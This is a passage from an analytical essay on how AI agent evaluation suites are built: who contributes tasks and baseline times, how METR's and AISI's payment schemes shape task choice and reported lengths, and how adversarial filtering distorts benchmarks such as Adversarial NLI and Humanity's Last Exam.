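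*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identified 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories, 73 of which came from universities or from collaborations between universities and companies. The 22 practitioners interviewed for it came from eight countries. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The interview sample probably overstates the role of academics, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. But the interviewees' shared background fits with earlier work cited in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), according to which most employees who red-team models have limited knowledge of fields such as law, history and ethics.

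These studies measured who takes part but did not measure which dangers the contributors miss. A computer scientist can read about fraud or consult an expert, and people from several countries may still write similar tasks if they all trained in the same field. For an autonomy suite, variety in occupation probably matters more than variety in nationality.

### What the tasks are about

METR's call listed five domains: software engineering, hacking, machine learning research, improving models after training, and general tasks including cybercrime. Even the cybercrime examples were largely technical. In one, the agent would research a target and write a deceptive email. In another, it would imitate a language model service to steal login details.

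The suite behind METR's first time horizon estimates was just as technical. The original paper, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, 66 single steps in software work that take a person seconds, and 7 day-long machine learning projects. Some tasks had a broader subject than the skill they required. One involves a simulation of moving molecules, but the agent only has to find and fix a bug in the input files.

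Terminal-Bench seems somewhat more varied, although the command line limits it too. Its 89 tasks span 16 categories, including security, games and data science, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the categories of 20 tasks selected from the suite: seven are software engineering, four are debugging, two are scientific computing, and the other seven are each in a different category. None is labelled as security. These 20 tasks may not represent the full suite, but more than half of them are ordinary programming work.

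A suite for agents can focus less on software than this. *SkillsBench* (2026) divides its 87 tasks into eight domains, and only 16 are in software engineering. Cybersecurity has fewer than eight tasks, though, so broadening a suite can also leave too few tasks in the areas that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing pools of contributors. Its source material came from developers who were not trying to write tests, rather than from invited authors. It collected 80,870 recordings that developers had shared of their own command-line sessions, used AI to turn them into 1,530 tasks, and compared these with 241 tasks from the first two versions of Terminal-Bench.

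The new tasks used 1,280 different commands, 91% of which never appeared in Terminal-Bench. Part of that difference is due to size, since the new collection is six times as large. But Terminal-Bench also had very few tasks about managing cloud servers or running groups of containers, which are isolated packages of software. An agent trying to copy itself across the internet might need those skills.

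Unfamiliar tools caused many failures. In 55% of failed runs, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One agent spent 56 steps building a document file by hand when the machine had programs that create that type of file. A suite whose authors all use the same few tools could miss this weakness and make a model look more capable than it is.

Chu and colleagues also reported a correlation of only 0.20 between eight models' scores on Terminal-Bench and their scores on 200 of the new tasks, and concluded that the new tasks test different abilities. With only eight models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also took the Terminal-Bench scores from official reports but ran the new tasks themselves, so differences in setup may have weakened the correlation.

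Recordings also leave out some kinds of tasks. People share only sessions they are happy for others to see, and Chu and colleagues removed any with malicious or destructive commands. Their method can therefore help a suite cover more everyday skills, but it is a poor source of tasks about attacks.

### The people who set human times

METR also relied on a narrow pool of people to estimate how long its tasks take humans. The HCAST team recruited these baseliners mainly through METR employees' professional networks, according to a passage that Nathan Witkin quoted in Transformer. The baseliners typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each.

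Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. The software engineers had more experience than the others. METR had no human baselines for 21 of the HCAST tasks and used its researchers' estimates instead.

Specialist tasks are particularly hard to time. On AXRP, Rein described a task that involves finding two inputs that give the same result under a modified version of MD5, an old method for producing a digital fingerprint of a file. Solving it requires knowledge of published attacks on MD5 and the ability to adapt them. Rein thought METR had only estimated how long this task would take. A pool recruited through colleagues may contain very few people with that knowledge, and their times may matter most for judging a hacking risk.

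METR also tested how much familiarity with a codebase matters. It gave outside contractors a small set of issues from its own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The maintainers already knew the code, so the gap can't be attributed to skill alone.

The choice of people therefore strongly affects how capable a model appears. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. If the same gap applied throughout the suite, that would correspond to 6 to 22 minutes of work by someone who knew the code well. A reader who assumed the 110 minutes referred to experienced staff working on their own project would greatly overestimate how much of their work o3 could do.

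But outsiders are sometimes the right comparison. Like the contractors, the agents had no prior knowledge of METR's code, and their results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A hacker entering a company's network for the first time similarly lacks prior knowledge of it. The maintainers' times are more relevant to an AI company automating its own research.

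Witkin argued that METR could not generalise about "humans" from about three people per task, all recruited from the same social circle. METR also paid them by the hour, which may have slowed them down. In notes from January 2026 responding to critics in general, one of the paper's main authors agreed that top engineers would be faster, but said the most important result was the rate of improvement, not any one model's time horizon.

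If experts were faster by the same factor on every task, METR's reply would be correct. Every time horizon would shrink by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold error would mean that models reach a given time horizon about two years later than estimated.

Witkin's answer was that the error may grow with the length of the task. An expert can hardly be much faster at a task that takes seconds, but might finish a long one in a fraction of the time. Suppose an expert's time T depends on a baseliner's time t as follows:

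T = a × t^k

When k is 1, experts have the same advantage on every task. When k is less than 1, their advantage grows with task length, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by k. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. If experts had no advantage on the shortest tasks and were 5 to 18 times faster on the longest, k would be 0.83 to 0.69. A measured doubling time of seven months would then become 8.5 to 10 months, and growth would still be very fast.

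The same error could distort recent trends more, because recent models differ mainly on longer tasks. If experts were no faster on a ten-minute task but ten times faster on a ten-hour one, k over that range would be about 0.44, and the doubling time would more than double. Similarly, METR acknowledges in its notes that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could have misled it about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

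There is some evidence that the choice of people can affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need to fix each one. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for METR's suite over a similar period. The researchers think part of the difference arose because the annotators underestimated how long contractors would take on the easiest issues. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the people.

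METR's reply therefore works well for its long-run forecast. It works less well for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous now, because a time horizon several times too long could cause a false alarm.

### Separating the pool from the call

The focus on software in METR's tasks comes at least partly from its call for tasks. Under METR's criteria, even fraud investigators would have had to send mostly technical tasks. The call for difficult bugs left contributors even less choice, since it specified the kind of problem and listed Python as the preferred language.

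Within those limits, what contributors do depends more on who is in the pool. METR invited cybercrime tasks, but someone still had to know how criminals operate, which steps they find hard and where their plans usually fail. The call also doesn't account for the baseliners' backgrounds, because METR recruited them separately.

Often both causes are plausible. Ganguli and colleagues thought they might have received attacks involving code if they had recruited more experts or if their instructions had mentioned such attacks. Their data cannot distinguish between the two causes.

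Studies of language data have tested each cause separately. Parmar and colleagues varied whether one group of students saw examples, and Santy and colleagues showed the same items to people from different backgrounds. None of the agent-task studies described here sent the same call for tasks to two different pools of contributors. TerminalWorld changed the source of the tasks, but also how they were written, tested and selected.

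Researchers could test this directly by sending two versions of a call, one with examples and one without, to both software engineers and people who investigate fraud or cyberattacks. Reviewers who did not know the source of each proposal would then record which threats and skills it covered. If the investigators proposed different threats from the engineers under both versions, the contributor pool would be responsible. If the two groups differed only when they saw no examples, the examples would be keeping contributors from using knowledge they already had. Asking for ideas instead of finished tasks would let people who cannot use Docker take part.

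## How payment steers the choice and size of tasks

In its first call for tasks, METR offered most of the reward for building and testing software, even when the idea was the rarer contribution. It offered thousands of dollars for a finished task and $200 for a specification it was excited about. A fraud investigator who sent only a good idea would have received a 10% chance of $200, worth $20 on average, and only if METR turned the idea into a full specification.

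### What each evaluator paid for

By February 2024, METR was offering three times what it would cost to hire someone to complete the task, plus a percentage bonus for qualities such as relevance to a threat, diversity and easy setup. In METR's example, a task would take a software engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, so the base payment was $3,000, and a 50% bonus would raise it to $4,500. METR would probably pay no bonus if the task closely resembled others it had or a solution was online.

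METR later switched to paying at least $300 for each hour the task would take a professional, plus a bonus of up to 50% for tasks that were unique, relevant to threats and easy to run. The engineer's task would still earn $3,000. But the earlier formula depended on wages, so it would have paid $1,500 for a ten-hour task that required a specialist earning $50 an hour, and $6,000 if the specialist earned $200. The flat rate removed this advantage for tasks from well-paid occupations.

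METR decided how many hours to pay for based on a test run submitted by the author, a run of its own, or both. It did not count time spent waiting for a computer, such as an hour of model training. It could also pay less for repeated steps and for steps that nobody had tested. Without these rules, an author could have turned a two-hour task into a 20-hour one by asking for the same thing ten times.

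METR's smaller call for difficult bugs, *Send us example gnarly bugs*, offered contributors the greater of $200 or $60 for each hour they spent putting the code into METR's format. Once a bug met the six-hour minimum, its difficulty did not affect the standard payment. These terms suited programmers who already had a difficult bug, but did not encourage anyone to look for a harder one.

The UK's AISI also paid for labour, but at a much higher rate. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. The £2,000 for computing at the second stage meant that applicants did not have to risk their own money running models before AISI had accepted their work.

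### Paying for length or for labour

METR's main formula rewards the length of the finished task, whereas AISI's rewards the work of building it. Suppose a task takes a professional L hours to complete and its author H hours to build, and the author has a chance q of being paid. Ignoring bonuses, the author's expected earnings per hour are:

METR: q × $300 × L / H

AISI: q × r, where r is between £100 and £200

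Under METR's formula, an author earns most from a task that is slow to solve but quick to build. For example, someone might spend days finding a bug that the author inserted into a large program in minutes. By contrast, if a simulated bank with suspicious staff and working fraud checks took 60 hours to build but one hour to rob, METR's base payment would be $300, or $5 per hour of building. At AISI's rates, the same work would earn £6,000 to £12,000.

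METR paid more for longer tasks because it thought difficult tasks took more effort to develop and revealed more about an agent's abilities. It badly needed long tasks, and its payment formula encouraged people to write them. But a task's length is a poor guide to how much it costs to build a realistic opponent or a defended network, so the formula discouraged some tasks that METR's other criteria had already made difficult.

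AISI's formula avoids that problem but gives authors little reason to work quickly, and could reward them for overstating their hours. AISI said it would consider the development time "required", so it could pay for the hours a task should have taken instead of the hours an author claimed.

### Why a 50% bonus may be too small

A bonus for unusual or threat-relevant tasks has to make up for the risk of failure as well as the extra work. Authors are less likely to succeed in an unfamiliar area, and they get no pay for their work if the evaluator rejects the task. An invented example with two tasks shows how much this can matter. Each task would take a professional ten hours, but the second also earns METR's maximum bonus.

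| | Familiar software task | Unfamiliar high-risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bounty | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Hours of work | 30 | 60 |
| Expected earnings per hour | $80 | $37.50 |

The contributor earns less than half as much per hour for the high-risk task, despite the bonus. To match $80 an hour, the bounty would have to be $9,600, a 220% bonus. If METR instead paid £150 per development hour, the middle of AISI's range, the contributor would earn £75 an hour for the high-risk task and £120 for the other, only because the evaluator is less likely to accept the high-risk task.

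Rejecting unsuitable tasks early can raise expected hourly earnings without raising the bounty. Suppose the specification takes the first tenth of the time and every rejection comes at that stage. The high-risk task then takes six hours to specify and has a 50% chance of taking another 54, for an average of 33 hours. Expected earnings rise to about $68 an hour, compared with $98 for the familiar task. Both evaluators offered something similar. METR said it would name its price when it approved a specification, and AISI reviewed designs before anyone built them, but neither guaranteed that it would accept the finished work.

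METR's bonus also combined relevance and convenience, which can conflict. A task involving several machines might be highly relevant to self-replication but awkward to run, and the inconvenience could offset its relevance when the bonus was set. A separate bonus for each threat that lacked tasks would have given authors a clearer reason to write tasks about it.

Besides money, METR offered acknowledgements, possible co-authorship and a faster route through its hiring process. These probably appealed most to people who already wanted to work in AI safety, so they would have done little to widen the pool of contributors.

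### The attraction of writing the same task again

Learning an evaluator's format takes time, but an author who writes several tasks only has to do it once. One reader of METR's call, who designed data-analysis puzzles, said that half the difficulty would be getting used to the requirements, and was more inclined to take part if METR would pay for many similar puzzles. If learning the format took 20 hours and each puzzle took another 20, one puzzle would take 40 hours, but five would average 24 hours each.

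METR replied that it would probably want at least ten puzzles, and perhaps 50 if they were diverse, but would pay closer to $1,000 for each additional puzzle if it bought that many. The lower price made METR somewhat less likely to fill its suite with one person's ideas. But an evaluator could still find it cheaper to buy a tenth puzzle from someone who knows the format than a first task from someone who doesn't, even if the newcomer's task would test a neglected danger.

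The designer also had an unreleased puzzle but would not sell METR the right to keep it from human players, because using it only to test language models would be "too sad". METR might not have obtained that puzzle even with a larger bounty.

### When reported time determines the payment

Paying authors by task length gives them a financial interest in a number that the evaluator may later use to measure AI progress. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor, who posts as abstractapplic, described having to recruit and manage the person who tested the task. Both earned more if the tester reported a longer time. Abstractapplic was honest and trusted the tester, but was uneasy that the arrangement gave people a reason to exaggerate.

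METR's *Quality Assurance* instructions support this account. Task authors had to find their own testers, and each author and tester could split the bounty however they liked. Testers tracked their own time, so each extra hour they logged could earn the pair another $300 if METR accepted it. But METR asked testers to record their progress at regular intervals and save versions of their code, which would make it harder to hide a large exaggeration of their hours.

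The safeguards were weakest for very long tasks, where the most money was at stake. If a full test was impractical, METR allowed the tester to explore the task, describe an approach, complete parts of it with hints, and then estimate how long the whole task would take. If the task came from something like an old homework assignment, the author could also skip the full test and report how long the assignment had taken.

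METR also encouraged testers to use AI to finish faster, as long as they documented it, so some reported times may be much shorter than a person would need without AI.

These test runs affected METR's published results. For tasks that no human baseliner had completed successfully, Kwa and colleagues estimated the length from information such as how long the test runs and similar tasks took. METR's data listed the easy version of abstractapplic's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of those figures must be badly wrong, though this does not mean that anyone exaggerated.

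### Did the estimated times change the results?

Abstractapplic tested this by reproducing METR's main analysis and then dropping every task with an estimated time. The trend barely changed. It still predicted that AI systems would complete month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 if the analysis included only models from GPT-4o onwards.

Abstractapplic suggested two explanations. METR may have been good at correcting biased estimates, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no model passed them. If a model fails a task, it makes little difference to the fitted curve whether the task's length is listed as 10 hours or 20. Abstractapplic warned that this might not hold for later models.

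The warning was justified, because most of the longest tasks in the revised suite relied on estimates and models had begun to pass some of the hardest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) measured how unreliable such estimates were by comparing them with baselines on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the baseline-derived length, so a task listed at 16 hours might easily take 4 hours or 64. Individual baselines were somewhat better, with 80% within a factor of about three. If three people's baselines are averaged and their errors are independent, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.8.

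Even random errors in task lengths can bias time horizons upward. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a suite with no error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The errors made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, which fits abstractapplic's finding that they hardly affected the original trend.

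The calculation assumes that estimates are as likely to be too long as too short, so it does not account for the bounty biasing them in one direction. METR also cannot check for this bias on tasks that nobody completed, where it relies on estimates most, because there are no baselines to compare them with. A simple remedy would be to have the evaluator choose the testers and to pay them a fee that does not depend on the author's bounty.

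### Did hourly pay slow the baseliners down?

METR paid the people who produced its human baselines under a separate scheme. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour, according to a passage from the HCAST paper quoted in Transformer. Anyone who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time all baseliners had spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate times that average. METR's advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered the top rate of $100 an hour with bonuses of up to $150.

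Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer that METR's payment scheme made its human baseline times too long. People earned more by taking longer, and only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so the average baseliner had a financial reason to slow down. If Witkin is right, METR has overstated the time horizons of AI models.

The argument depends on whether baseliners have another task to do after finishing. Suppose three people earn $100 an hour and a task normally takes each of them four hours. A person with eight hours available could complete two such tasks and earn $800 in wages and $400 in success bonuses. Spending all eight hours on one task would earn the same wages but a bonus of about $267, even though the slow attempt would raise the average completion time. But if there were no second task, working slowly would earn that person $1,067 instead of $600.

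Baseliners seem to have had other tasks available, since Kwa and colleagues said the payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early so they could move to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR also recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and the recordings would have made obvious time-wasting risky. So hourly pay probably did not lengthen the baselines much, although only a comparison with people paid a fixed fee could settle this.

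Witkin had better evidence that the baselines were long for reasons other than payment. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. These delays would occur under almost any payment scheme.

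Hourly pay also could not have affected the listed length of every task. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, using software that stopped the clock as soon as they answered. The eight-hour machine learning tasks had a fixed length, and baseliners tried to get the highest score they could in that time. Less effort would have lowered the score a model needed to pass, but it would not have changed the listed length.

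### Leaving out failed attempts

Giving up early instead shortened measured task lengths, because METR averaged only successful attempts. Suppose three people would need 3, 5 and 12 hours to complete a task. The geometric mean of those times is 5.6 hours. If the third person gives up or reaches the eight-hour limit, the measured length falls to 3.9 hours, even though that person's failure is evidence that the task can take longer.

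For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts. On longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time. The researchers expected that some of those tasks took longer than their listed times, which would make models look less capable than they were. METR later noted that treating a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that a task takes more than five hours would increase the measured lengths.

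METR reasonably objected to counting every failure. Some people failed because they lacked the expertise, became bored or were interrupted, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a model. But the payment scheme contributed to the problem by rewarding people for abandoning difficult tasks. Paying more for a serious attempt at a long task, even an unsuccessful one, would have made the failures easier to interpret.

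The scheme also made people look unreliable. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, as they did for models, and got only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The researchers thought the incentives had made this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even this imperfect human data is a better standard than a fixed success rate such as 50%, and suggests that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. If the incentives led people to give up on tasks they could have finished, models would appear to catch up too soon.

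### What helped crowdworkers write better items

Experiments on language data suggest that changing how people work often fails to improve what they write. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared five ways of collecting examples of whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard method, workers wrote sentences from scratch, while in some of the alternatives they edited an existing sentence. The researchers gathered 8,500 training examples with each method, trained models on each set, and measured how well the training carried over to other language tasks. None of the four new methods beat the standard one on this measure, although all four reduced annotation artifacts.

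Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) had more success in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol for Difficult NLU Data Collection Tasks?* They asked crowdworkers to write hard multiple-choice questions about a passage. Asking writers to explain their reasoning did not make the questions harder for models, and neither did feedback and selection based on other crowdworkers' judgments. Training the writers, then giving them repeated feedback and selecting them based on experts' judgments, did make them harder. On questions where human judges agreed unanimously, the gap between human and model accuracy was on average twice as large as with the standard method.

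Neither experiment isolates the effect of higher pay, and writing a question takes far less work than building an agent task. But expert feedback could plausibly help bounty contributors too, by preventing wasted work and making acceptance more likely. AISI planned to give applicants repeated feedback while they built their evaluations, and METR promised that from January 2024 it would respond to ideas and specifications within 48 hours. In the invented example, if feedback raised the high-risk task's chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.8 and cut the work from 60 hours to 45, the contributor's expected pay with METR's existing 50% bonus would be $80 an hour, the same as for the familiar task.

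## Filtering tasks by what current models fail

Evaluators often prefer submitted tasks that current models fail, because a suite that models already pass can't show whether the next model is better. In experiments on language datasets, this approach, known as adversarial data collection, made tests harder, but it also changed which skills they covered and favoured questions whose answers people disagreed about. There seem to be no comparable experiments on agent tasks.

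The rule became popular because language tests were becoming too easy for models. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that the organisers of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, asked other researchers for tasks in 2019. They had to exclude most submissions because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. By 2021, models had effectively saturated the eight tasks that had still been hard for BERT.

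Easy tests also have to be much larger. Bowman and Dahl point out that distinguishing a score of 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as distinguishing 80% from 81%. An evaluator who pays thousands of dollars for each agent task can't afford that, though a language researcher might.

### How people write questions that models fail

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built *Adversarial NLI*, a test of whether models can tell if a statement follows from a passage. A crowdworker saw a short passage and a required answer, such as "definitely correct", and wrote a statement to match. A model then judged the statement, and the worker saw the probability the model gave each answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

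If the model was wrong, two other people checked the worker's answer, and a third settled any disagreement. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed error. One passage described a journalist's assassination, and the worker wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him. The model did not label this as following from the passage, probably because it didn't recognise the idiom.

The researchers ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the new questions after each one. Every test question had produced a confirmed error from the model or models used in that round. In the first round, against BERT, 18% of the workers' statements produced confirmed errors. In the second, against versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa, the figure was 8%, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Hard questions therefore took more work to write as models improved.

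An evaluator can also collect questions as usual and then delete those that a model answers correctly. This is cheaper, but the writers get no feedback, so they can't learn where the model is weak and write more questions that target the same weakness.

### Why some experiments found gains and others losses

Most of the experiments used the collected questions to train models rather than test them. The results are still evidence about coverage, because a model trained on a narrow set of questions will often do badly on ordinary ones.

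For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected 36,000 questions about short passages, keeping only questions that a model answered wrongly. The model was BiDAF, an older one, for a third of the questions, BERT for another third, and RoBERTa, the strongest, for the rest. The researchers then trained RoBERTa separately on 10,000 ordinary questions and on 10,000 from each of these sets, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct ones. RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions when a stronger model had filtered its training questions. It scored 82.8 after training on ordinary questions, 80.0 after training on questions BiDAF had failed, and 72.1 after training on questions RoBERTa itself had failed.

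But training on questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly also raised RoBERTa's score on DROP, another difficult dataset, from 39.4 to 55.4. When Bartolo and colleagues added adversarial questions to a large ordinary training dataset instead of replacing it, RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions did not fall.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions in the ordinary way, write questions meant to fool BERT, or write questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages and earned $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each success, so they could double their pay.

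Adversarial training mostly helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa gained 6 to 9 points on three of them after training on questions that had fooled BERT. On 12 datasets from other sources, ordinary training usually worked better. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of them after ordinary training than after adversarial training, by more than 10 points on six.

Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups' questions to the attempt to fool a model. In two equally large samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good at dates and people, so workers learned to stop asking about them. The incentive narrowed what people wrote, and discarding their unsuccessful attempts narrowed it further.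 Training on a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions usually gave better results than training only on the ones that had fooled the model.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds, using only ten passages so that models could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The researchers tested the resulting models on about 1,000 statements that they and other experts had written without a model's help.

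For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By the end, the data collected against the retrained model was best, with 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data. Retraining probably helped because a trick stopped working once the model had learned it, so workers had to find new ones. These workers also wrote the most varied statements of the three groups. But each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and all three kinds of data gave similar results on tests that did not use the ten passages.

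These findings are compatible. Questions selected because one model fails them overrepresent that model's weaknesses. They are useful alongside ordinary questions, or when repeated rounds keep changing which weaknesses workers look for, but are a poor substitute for ordinary questions when researchers collect them in one round against one model. A bounty that checks all its submissions against the same generation of models is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' single round than to Wallace and colleagues' twenty rounds.

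### Whether filtered tests are fair to every model

The training experiments provide little evidence on whether a filtered test ranks models correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using four existing datasets and 18 models. With one model at a time as the filter, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representation of the text. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

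Filtering made the tests much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, but when the strongest model was the filter, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on which one did the filtering. Some of this variation was noise, since a few questions can change a model's rank when all the scores are within ten points of each other.

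When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions it had filtered, it almost always dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Noise does not explain this pattern. They saw signs of the same problem in tests that people had written to fool a model, but they had only two such datasets and drew no strong conclusion.

Nie and colleagues gave RoBERTa and BERT identical training on ordinary data, and RoBERTa scored higher on both ordinary tests they reported, including MNLI (90.8% to 86.7%). On the third-round questions, which workers had written to fool versions of RoBERTa, BERT scored 28.8% and RoBERTa 22.1%. On the first-round questions, written to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored zero. Anyone who saw only the third-round scores would have concluded that BERT, the weaker model, was better.

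Luck also affects which questions pass the filter. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three filter models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of their own test questions exactly right, because the researchers had kept only the questions they failed. The retrained copies got between 12% and 19% exactly right, although they were no more capable. If an evaluator filters tasks with one model and then tests its successor, some of the apparent progress may be due to the same luck.

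### How filtering can reverse a ranking

Bowman and Dahl object that filtering can remove the questions that test a skill the task requires if the filter model already has that skill. The test then gives other models no credit for it. They also warn that filtering rewards models for differing from the filter model, even if they are no better. A new model might make mistakes that the filter model doesn't, but the questions that would expose those mistakes are no longer in the test.

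This could mislead an evaluator. For example, suppose contributors submit 100 tasks that need skill A and 100 that need skill B. The filter model fails 80 of the A tasks and 20 of the B tasks, and the evaluator keeps only those 100. Two new models, M and N, then take the test.

| | Skill A | Skill B | Score on all 200 tasks | Score on the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks submitted | 100 | 100 | | |
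| Tasks kept | 80 | 20 | | |
| Model M | 60% | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Model N | 30% | 70% | 50% | 38% |

N leads by 10 points on the full set of tasks, but M leads by 14 on the filtered suite. The ranking reverses only because the filter raised A's share of the suite from 50% to 80%, and M leads whenever that share is above 62.5%.

The example assumes that filtering doesn't change how often M and N succeed within each skill. In practice, the tasks that the filter model fails are probably harder than those it passes, so both models' scores would fall. The score of a model that resembles the filter model would probably fall more, as in Phang and colleagues' experiments.

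If skill A were finding software bugs and skill B were running online scams, N would look safer on the filtered suite despite being far better at running scams. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting the two skills separately, or by giving each skill the weight it had before filtering, which would restore the scores of 40% and 50%. But the evaluator would have to record which skills the rejected tasks tested. Only 20 tasks would also remain for skill B, so N's 70% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for 100 tasks.

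### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built this way is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Contributors had to test each question on several leading models, and only questions the models did badly on went forward. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed. After two rounds of expert review and some later corrections and removals, the final set had 2,500 questions, fewer than 4% of the attempts. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that models' low scores partly result from this design. The early scores therefore did not measure how well models answered expert questions in general.

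FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, later audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions that had no images. About 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research supported about half of the 321 answers audited, and that about a fifth depended on interpretation.

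*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, approved 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. The share of original answers that were right may be higher than the 27% of questions approved unchanged, since some repairs may have fixed only the wording or the explanation, and many of the unsettled questions may be sound. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version than on the original. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those items account for the whole gain, they make up between 18% and 33% of the exam, a range that includes FutureHouse's figure.

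There is some reason for caution about the size of the gain. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrections could still lean towards answers that models tend to give.

Even honest contributors and fairly careful reviewers would have had trouble keeping faulty questions out, because a model "fails" any question whose listed answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% have a wrong answer. A model that can answer 80% of the sound questions fails 190 of them, along with all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share has risen from 5% to 21%. In general, if e is the share of submissions that are faulty and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the faulty share after filtering is:

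e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

A better filter model leaves a larger share of faulty questions. If the model can answer 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions left after filtering are faulty. If reviewers then caught half of the faulty questions, the rest would make up 12% of the test with the weaker model and 34% with the stronger one. A perfect model would score at most 88% or 66% on these tests, and evaluators might mistake the missing points for a limit on its abilities.

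Prizes can add to the problem. After several failed attempts, a contributor may write a question that beats the models only because it contains a mistake, and they have little reason to look for it. Ambiguity can also get a question through the filter. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, stronger filters left more questions on which the original annotators had disagreed. People also did somewhat worse on Bartolo and colleagues' questions when the filter model was stronger, though some of those questions may just have been harder.

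### Difficulty rules for agent tasks

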